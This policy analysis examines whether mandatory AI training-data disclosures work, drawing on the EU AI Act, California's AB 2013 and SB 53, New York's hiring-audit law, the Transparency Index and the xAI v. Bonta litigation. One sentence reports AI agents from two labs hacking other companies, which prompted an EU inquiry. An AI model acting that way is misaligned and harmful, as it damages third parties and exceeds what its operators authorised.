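Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law behind the inventory requires factories above a certain size to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, but it doesn't limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site.

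Reported releases of the chemicals tracked from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the press or public had responded.

It is hard to say how much of the fall the inventory caused, because nobody has comparable figures from before the law and Congress tightened air-pollution rules in 1990. Companies also report their own estimates, so some reductions may reflect new ways of calculating. Still, the inventory had users who could act on it. Newspapers and environmental groups could rank the worst polluters, residents could oppose a factory's permit, and managers saw totals that some had never added up.

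Figures for compute and energy are the closest AI equivalent, because outsiders could rank them. However, companies usually give these figures to regulators in confidence, if at all. Public disclosures about training data are mostly descriptions, such as "a variety of sources", which journalists can't rank.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but the law doesn't require employers to meet that or any other standard.

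For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers an employer only if the software's output outweighs every other factor in its decision or overrides human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets that test, so two companies using identical software could reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can count the companies that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law, a situation Wright and his co-authors call "null compliance".

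The published results were also suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools scored below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a bad result could help an applicant bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Developers have a similar reason to keep their AB 2013 disclosures vague.

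Official checks did little to help. New York City reviewed audits published by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city received only two complaints in two years.

As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the law relied on job applicants to read the audits, judge whether the software might be biased against them, and decide whether to apply. Few applicants could find the audits, and none of the audits explained the results well enough to guide that decision. Somebody who needs a job also can't easily turn one down over a statistic. One employer did tell the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour.

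### Who could use the AI disclosures

The same question can be put to the main AI disclosure rules.

| Disclosure | Main users | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Copyright owners, privacy regulators, researchers | Look for grounds to complain, sue or ask further questions |
| California AB 2013 summary | Customers, copyright owners | Very little if the summary is vague, since most competitors use similar data |
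| EU documentation for downstream providers | Companies building products | Plan tests, negotiate terms or choose another model |
| EU documentation for authorities | AI Office, national authorities | Demand better answers; the AI Office can also fine the provider |
| California SB 53 public report | State officials, journalists, researchers | Criticise weak testing; the attorney general can seek penalties |
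| Notice of a large training run | Governments | Prepare tests and ask about security |

The critics' evidence doesn't count equally against all disclosure rules. Disclosures to companies and governments are the most likely to work, because these users have staff to read them and can act on what they read. Rules that rely on consumer choice look much more like New York's hiring law. The public summary of training data falls in between. Few chatbot users will read one, but a newspaper's lawyers might, and one successful legal claim could affect every developer.

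A clear compute threshold also avoids part of New York's problem, because a developer can't escape the duty to disclose by describing its decision-making differently, though it can still misstate how much compute it used.

### Access, audits and direct limits

Critics want to supplement disclosure, or in some cases replace it, with stronger measures. One is access to the data itself. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that researchers with direct access could study how training works and whether measures to reduce risk succeed. They could also look for problems that disclosure forms don't cover.

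Independent audits would have a qualified person assess the company on the public's behalf, but New York City's experience shows that their value depends on the details of the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to settle how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see how the vendor built it. An audit of an AI product would face the same problem unless the law also covered the developer of the underlying model.

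Governments could also restrict data use directly, for instance by banning training on pirated books or requiring a licence for certain kinds of work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then ask what would help. Even Weil and colleagues, who are friendlier to disclosure, would ban mercury in food rather than label it. A ban protects people who never read disclosures, but legislators would first have to settle the disputes over copyright and privacy that a disclosure law lets them postpone.

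Shen and her co-authors would keep disclosure but narrow it. They recommend giving each rule a clear goal, using a standard format on a common website, and designing the rule for journalists, researchers and others who can interpret the results.

Defenders of disclosure reply that all these measures require some information to start with. A researcher can't request a dataset without knowing that it exists, and an auditor needs records to examine. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that when the *Washington Post* investigated what chatbots learn from, it analysed C4, a public dataset, because OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT's training data. New York's audit law might have worked better if employers had first had to register the software they used.

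The lawsuit against Anthropic supports this reply. In their complaint, the authors relied on the company's use of the Pile, a public dataset whose creators had documented that it included a collection of pirated books. The millions of other pirated copies became known only after the authors sued.

The reply best supports keeping records and showing them to somebody with the power to act. An inspector enforcing a ban on pirated books would need to see where a developer got each book, but the developer wouldn't have to publish the list. Publication matters more when the inspector is slow or the agency has no staff, because authors and journalists can use the list to start an investigation themselves.

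## Whether a legal duty changes what developers disclose

Some developers publish a good deal voluntarily, so a disclosure made under a legal duty might have happened anyway. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Mistral would have published without the EU's AI Act. The best alternative is to compare what the same companies published before and after enforcement began, and to compare the information they must publish with the information they may withhold.

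Two research groups track what AI developers disclose. One, led from Stanford University, has scored companies on their openness since 2023, when hardly any legal duties applied. The other, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, counts and grades the training data summaries that the AI Act requires.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company and its main model. (A foundation model is much the same as a general-purpose AI model.) Each yes earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 100. The ranking of thirteen companies that Stanford HAI announced in December 2025 was the third edition.

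In that edition, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 covered what happens after release, such as who uses the model and for what. One indicator is whether the company discloses the compute it used in the final training run, and another is whether it has published its terms of use.

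The researchers have changed how they collect the answers. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and scored only those that did. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, partly using an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

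The Index therefore measures both what companies have published and how willing they are to answer researchers. It also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company gets the same score for naming its cloud provider as for stating its training compute, although the compute figure is far more useful to a regulator.

### Three years of scores

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
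| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Share of points for data | 20% | 34% | 31% for how companies acquired it, 15% for its size and contents |
| Share of points for compute | 17% | 51% | 26% |

The average transparency index score rose by 21 points between October 2023 and May 2024. Much of the increase came from asking companies for information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that information companies disclosed for the first time during the exercise added 14 points to the average. Although no law required it to, Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

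The following year, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

The 2025 scores were very uneven. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Developers of the models thought to have taken the most compute revealed the least about it.

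This fits poorly with the economic theory of voluntary disclosure, which predicts that developers will volunteer compute figures more readily than data sources because the figures take so little work to prepare. Even the 26% for compute overstates how much developers disclose, since the most common point was for naming whoever supplied the computers. Google told the researchers that it withholds FLOP figures because rivals could combine them with the number of parameters and work out something of its methods. If Google is right, publishing a compute figure may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, even though the figure takes little work to prepare.

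Two of the largest companies, Google and Meta, also became less reliable about publishing reports with their new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. Meta had described Llama 3 in great detail but published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

The Index supports the theory in one respect. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. IBM advertises its models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. Business customers evidently lead some companies to disclose more, though Amazon, which the Index also classes as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

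### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but about two-thirds of that came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. Five companies that averaged about 63 dropped out, which accounts for roughly 2.6 points of the overall fall. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and lowered the overall average by another 8.5 points.

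Harder questions may explain part of the remaining 6 points. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Another possible reason is that a company can include facts in its report that no outsider could find, and the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before.

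However, the average fall was only 6 points because two of the nine companies made large gains. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost an average of nearly 15. Mistral lost 37.

The most convincing evidence of a real decline comes from facts that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next, because it doesn't depend on how the questions were worded. Wan and colleagues list several cases. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but it gave neither figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft as its cloud provider, then stopped answering the question. Meta stated how many chips it used, but later gave only the chip type and total hours.

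These examples are too few to measure an industry-wide trend, but they show that voluntary disclosure is easy to reverse. AI21 Labs only had to leave a question blank. A company that wanted to stop making a legally required disclosure would have to break the law, go to court or lobby for an amendment.

The 2025 edition is still the latest, so no Index score covers the period since the EU began enforcing its rules. Wan and colleagues predicted that the required summaries would raise scores for training data in 2026. They had matched their data indicators to the EU template, so the next edition will help test that prediction.

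### From 5 summaries to 80

By January 2026, five months after the duty to publish a summary of training data took effect for new models, the Dublin researchers had found only five summaries. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none as of March, according to Tech Policy Press.

Some companies offered a substitute, such as Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which briefly described the training data by broad category, including synthetic data and data from Google's own business operations. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that large developers failed to meet even the Commission's diluted standard. Vague disclosures also led the Commission to question whether leading companies were complying, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

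The number of public summaries rose sharply as enforcement approached. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported the figures in its title on 7 August, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 fits this pattern. The law required OpenAI to publish it by the model's release in the EU on 23 April. It is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

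The 80 summaries come from only 28 providers, and Microsoft alone published 20 of them. Several of Microsoft's summaries cover models it released in 2023, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. Summaries for those models are not due until August 2027, so Microsoft seems to have cleared its backlog early.

The 46 missing summaries include 14 for Google models, six for Anthropic models and four for OpenAI models. Anthropic has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but apparently not for 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. It may have started with the models it was releasing as enforcement approached, but it would still have to publish summaries for the earlier three because it released them after the duty began.

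AIAL calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries are open to dispute. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that one summary might be enough if Luna is the base model for Sol and the two don't differ significantly. The list may also be too short, because it includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot. AIAL had noted in August that few Chinese developers had published anything.

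IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 Index, yet the Dublin researchers couldn't find a summary for any of IBM's four listed models or Writer's two. Perhaps both companies published summaries where the researchers didn't look, or perhaps they considered their existing documentation sufficient. Either way, a company can be very open without completing the official form, and counting forms doesn't capture that openness.

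### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, broke the EU template into 242 questions to judge what companies disclose in their summaries, not just whether they publish them. A grader scores each applicable answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate, then multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25 based on how important the researchers think the information is.

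The weights strongly affect the score. The question about the model's EU release date has a weight of 1. Four questions about the list of most-crawled websites have a weight of 25 each, because a copyright owner can do more with that list than with almost anything else on the form.

Every summary gets a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether readers can find and understand it. An A+ requires at least 95% of the available points, a B+ 80%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

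The researchers acknowledge that they chose the weights subjectively. They also assume that most statements are accurate unless something contradicts them, so a well-presented but false summary could score well. Some heavily weighted questions concern information the law doesn't require, such as the web addresses of individual works. A mediocre grade therefore gives the AI Office a reason to examine a summary, but it doesn't establish a breach.

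AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. For transparency, 46 of them got a C or C+, 15 did better and three did worse. The usefulness grades were lower. Twenty-seven summaries got a D+ or below, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
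| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

Most of the developers with high grades had decided to be open about their data before the law required it. Pleias, a French start-up, trains on openly licensed and public-domain text. The Swiss AI Initiative released its model's training data and code along with the parameters. Bria AI sells image models trained on licensed pictures, so a detailed summary helps it market them. The law did little to make these developers more open, but it gave them a common format.

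Open developers aren't especially forthcoming. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, but its summary is among the worst. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The definition is voluntary, and developers can ignore it without losing customers.

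### What the summaries leave out

In August AIAL found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. Common Crawl publishes a new archive every month or so, and without knowing the version, a newspaper can't tell which of its pages a developer might have used.

Other gaps were particular to one company. Mistral didn't identify its crawler, so website owners wouldn't know what to block. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, even where it had trained the models differently. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention any measures to remove child sexual abuse material from the training data. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter out illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them for the model in question.

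The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The researchers found some of the others almost by accident, on pages that ordinary searches had missed, so some of the increase in the count since January could come from better searching.

A developer can complete the form carefully and still reveal little about how much text it used. The top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, which Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both exceeded in 2024. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. All three models would go in the same band, so the band no longer distinguishes one large model from another.

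Voluntary disclosure of training data size has been more informative than what the law requires. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer all disclosed the size of their training data in the 2025 Index. A company that used to publish an exact figure could now just tick the box for the largest size range. There is no evidence yet that any company has done this, but it is a risk when the legal minimum is lower than what some companies already disclose.

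The Dublin researchers want the AI Office to treat the summaries as information people should be able to act on. They hope it will identify failings that recur across many companies and address those first, through guidance or enforcement. They also want developers to publish the summaries in a consistent place and format, alongside the rest of a model's documentation. The Commission intends to revise the template over time, and the researchers have sent it recommendations.

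The template could add a higher size band and require developers to state which version of any public archive they used. Both improvements would be easy to make and would reveal little to competitors. The lists of websites are missing because developers have not supplied them, even though the template already requires them.

### The filings in California

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026, seven months before the EU could fine anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all posted statements under it. They describe training data mostly by broad category, such as public web material, data from other companies, user data and synthetic data. They are not detailed enough for an author to check for a particular book or website, or for a newspaper to find out which of its competitors has sold a licence. Orr had these early filings in mind when he complained of theatre.

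Vague statements are still useful evidence about the effect of a law. xAI earned no points for training data in the 2025 Index and was suing to block AB 2013, so it very likely would not have posted its statement without a legal duty.

In March 2026 OpenAI and xAI had not published the summary that the EU required, even though that duty was older than California's. One possible reason is that California's attorney general could already go to court, while the European Commission could not impose fines until August. Another is that California requires only a high-level summary, which a company can write quickly, while the EU form requires the company to find out what its crawlers visited.

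### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright.

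The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models separate questions about safety, asking how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies. She said not every provider had received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

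Mätzler, the lawyer who represents model providers, considers the title "Simple request for information" misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it no longer has to rely entirely on what companies choose to tell it.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not replying. It can also run its own evaluation of a model or order the company to take particular measures. Companies therefore have much more reason to answer a formal request from the Commission than a questionnaire from Stanford.

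Between August and December, the number of summaries roughly doubled. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer AIAL had found with a summary. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published them too. The requests may have prompted some of the new summaries, but nobody outside the Commission knows which companies were among the 30.

In October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the Act's enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The investigation will take up staff time that the Office might otherwise have spent on vague summaries, though according to AIAL it was still checking compliance with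 the summary requirement in early December.

### What the law appears to have changed

Most of the summaries from large commercial developers probably exist because of the law. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in the 2025 Index for disclosing how they acquired their data, and OpenAI earned only 8% of those available. All four have since published summaries in the EU, most of which got a C or C+ for transparency. The two scoring systems aren't comparable, but even with poor summaries, these developers now disclose more than they did before.

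Publicity is the main alternative explanation. The Dublin researchers were naming companies that hadn't filed, and journalists were reporting their findings. But Stanford's researchers had been publishing unflattering scores since 2023, and most of the companies they scored in both 2024 and 2025 became less open. Publicity probably works better when it draws attention to a breach of the law, because it is harder for a company to dismiss a reporter's question about why it ignored a legal duty than one about its rank in an academic index.

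A growing number of models would also produce more summaries, but it can't explain why OpenAI, Google and xAI had none in March, when all three already had models on the market that needed one.

The legal duty alone seems to have achieved very little. Developers published five summaries in the first five months, and the big increase came when fines were close. Bank reporting in the United States followed a similar pattern, with few banks complying until regulators imposed penalties. The timing also suggests that those first five months are a better guide than the later total to what a mandate achieves without an enforcer.

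Comparing different kinds of information makes the law's influence easier to see.

| Information | Must developers publish it in the EU? | What they have published |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Yes | 80 summaries by December 2026 |
| Most-crawled websites | Yes | No specific websites in the summaries AIAL had found by August 2026 |
| Training compute | No, but regulators can request it | 2 of 13 companies in 2025 |
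| Energy used in training | No, but regulators can request it | 2 of 13 companies in 2025 |
| Names of licensed data sources | No | 1 of 13 companies in 2025 |
| Terms of use | Not under the AI Act | All 13 companies in 2025 |

The last row shows that developers publish documents that help them even when no AI law requires it. Terms of use, for example, protect a developer in court. Developers have rarely volunteered information that mainly helps outsiders, and the training-data summary is the only item of that kind to have become common.

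The list of websites is an important exception, because developers mostly left it out despite having the same legal duty to publish it and facing the same fines. They may expect the AI Office to pursue companies with no summary before those with an incomplete one. Relying on that would be sensible in a regulator's first few months but riskier later. So far the law has had a large effect on whether companies file and a much smaller one on how much they reveal.

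Compute is the best comparison for training data, because the same companies hold both kinds of information and have similar reasons to keep them secret. In December 2026 the data scientist Hannah Ritchie and her colleagues at Our World in Data were still asking the leading developers to publish the training compute of each model. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) points out that the companies know the figures and could release them at once, and she quotes recent promises of openness from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

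While arguing for new legislation, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The disclosure has some value, but it gives only an upper limit for most of the models and no exact figures.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher in the 2025 Index than those that didn't, but the law probably didn't cause the gap. The code appeared midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues don't think it had influenced the results. More open companies were probably more willing to sign.

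### How to find out

The next edition of the Transparency Index could provide a much better test if the researchers keep the same indicators and companies. They could compare the change in scores for training data, where the EU now requires publication, with the change for compute, where it doesn't. Suppose data scores rose from 30% to 50% while compute scores rose from 25% to 28%. The companies' general attitude to openness might explain about 3 percentage points of the rise in data scores, leaving about 17 that the law could plausibly have caused.

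This method would fail if something else affected only one of the two. For example, a large copyright settlement might make companies more willing to talk about their data because they no longer feared a lawsuit. Researchers would also have to separate information that companies published anyway from information they disclosed only because the Index team asked, which accounted for about a quarter of the average score in 2024.

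Archived copies of company websites could also help by showing when each summary first appeared, which the present totals don't. If most of the 39 summaries found by August had appeared in the last two weeks of July, that would be very strong evidence that the enforcement deadline prompted them. New models and growing familiarity with the form would better explain a steady flow since January. The Commission could publish the names of the companies it contacted on 24 August, so that researchers could check whether those companies filed sooner than the rest.

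Successive summaries from the same company show little sign so far that quality improves under supervision. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all received the same pair of grades. Anthropic's transparency grade rose from C to C+ with Claude Haiku 5.5, which could mean that the company has started to respond to supervision or that the grading was more lenient.

The law's later deadline for older models provides another test of whether a legal duty changes disclosure. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027. They include the versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's o3 that the researchers scored in the 2025 Index. Their developers have already written summaries for newer models, so they could publish summaries for the older ones at any time. If they wait until July 2027, the deadline will be the obvious explanation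 for the timing.

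## The legal limits on compelled disclosure

xAI posted a statement about its training data in California while suing to overturn the law that required it. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, is one of the first major tests of whether a US state can make AI developers describe how they train their models. It could affect laws on safety reports as well as training data, because much of the company's argument would apply to almost any compulsory disclosure.

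### xAI v. Bonta so far

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three claims under the US Constitution: that the law forces it to speak, that it takes the company's property without payment, and that it is too vague to follow.

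In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. The court also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which fell short of the likelihood required. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

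In this refusal, Bernal decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). He didn't settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

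### Three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. US courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech so that states can still require ingredient lists and warnings on medicine.

The most relaxed test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

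The Supreme Court set the middle test, intermediate scrutiny, in *Central Hudson* (1980), when it struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electricity companies. Under this test, a state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't much broader than it needs to be. The hardest test, strict scrutiny, requires a compelling interest and a law that fits it closely, and few laws survive it.

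Both sides in xAI's case can draw on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients about the state's free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide and a controversial subject. xAI cites the case to support strict scrutiny, although the Court found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. The Court also said it wasn't questioning the legality of factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, which helps California.

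The choice of test may decide the case. Suppose California has to justify requiring a developer to say whether its training data includes copyrighted work. Under *Zauderer*, it would be enough that the answer could reasonably help people choose a product. Under the middle test, xAI could object that nearly every large developer would answer yes, so the answer wouldn't help anyone choose. Under strict scrutiny, California would also have to explain why a less intrusive method, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure, wouldn't work.

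### Whether a training summary is commercial speech

Bernal applied the middle test because he thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech. He relied on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld, by two to one, an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report and explain certain prices. The majority treated economic facts about a particular product as commercial speech even when the company would rather say nothing.

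xAI thinks *Stolfi* was wrong. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed in the Supreme Court to support the drug companies, argues that commercial speech means proposing a sale, as an advertisement does. A company that keeps quiet about its training data isn't proposing anything. The brief also warns that *Stolfi* has no stopping point. Shoppers might like to know how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work, or how Hermès decides who can buy a Birkin bag, and a state could demand those facts too.

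California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the state wants the most relaxed test, from *Zauderer*. A coalition of scholars and campaign groups asks for the same test in Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). It compares the summaries to ingredient labels on food, where companies would also rather not list saturated fat. It adds that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when arguing that the data was a trade secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government, also favours a relaxed test and thinks xAI has not shown an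 undue burden.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the information matters for more than shopping. It says that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. That is a serious public interest, but AB 2013 is poorly suited to serving it because none of the law's twelve disclosure topics specifically covers dangerous material.

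xAI also claims that California is discriminating between viewpoints. The law exempts some security, aviation and military systems, and its supporters hoped it would expose bias. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, finds the argument about exemptions weak and notes that developers don't have to report anything about bias. An exemption for autopilots is hard to see as taking sides in a debate.

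### Facts, predictions and other people's data

The Ninth Circuit had already limited the state's power to compel disclosure in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content, because complying would have required them to reveal their opinions on disputed subjects.

Nine days before xAI's hearing, the court made a similar distinction in a case about climate reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California can, for now, require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The judges applied the middle test to those figures. They applied strict scrutiny to reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, because these concern other people's conduct,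 and to reports on climate risk, because companies would have to make predictions and value judgements. The court found that both of these requirements probably violate the First Amendment.

Most of AB 2013 resembles the part that survived, because it covers facts about a developer's own past conduct, such as when it collected its data and whether it paid for them. The closest parallel to suppliers' emissions is a dataset that somebody else compiled, where the developer may have to guess whether it contains personal information. The parallel is imperfect because the developer has a copy it can search, whereas a carmaker can't inspect every supplier's electricity bill.

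The climate ruling may be a bigger problem for SB 53, which requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including predictions about how people might misuse a model. California could reply that developers write their own safety frameworks and merely summarise work they have already done. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the climate judges objected partly to a framework that the state had prescribed and to a politically contested subject.

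### Trade secrets as property

California and federal law define a trade secret much as EU law does, as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. It describes confidentiality agreements, security alerts and limits on which employees can open which datasets, and for how long.

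The motion gives legal data as an example. Most developers would think of collecting judgments from courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious site might train a better model. The developer's secret is that it found the judgments on that site worth using, not the judgments themselves, which anyone can read. A federal court in California has accepted that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, which partly answers Open Future's point that a freely available dataset can't be one.

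The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to disclose some of it. The answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each piece of data:

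- Before October 1972 the law promised nothing about confidentiality, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- From then until September 1978 the law promised to protect trade secrets, so disclosure could be a taking.
- After that the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their data, so a company that still applied had accepted the risk.

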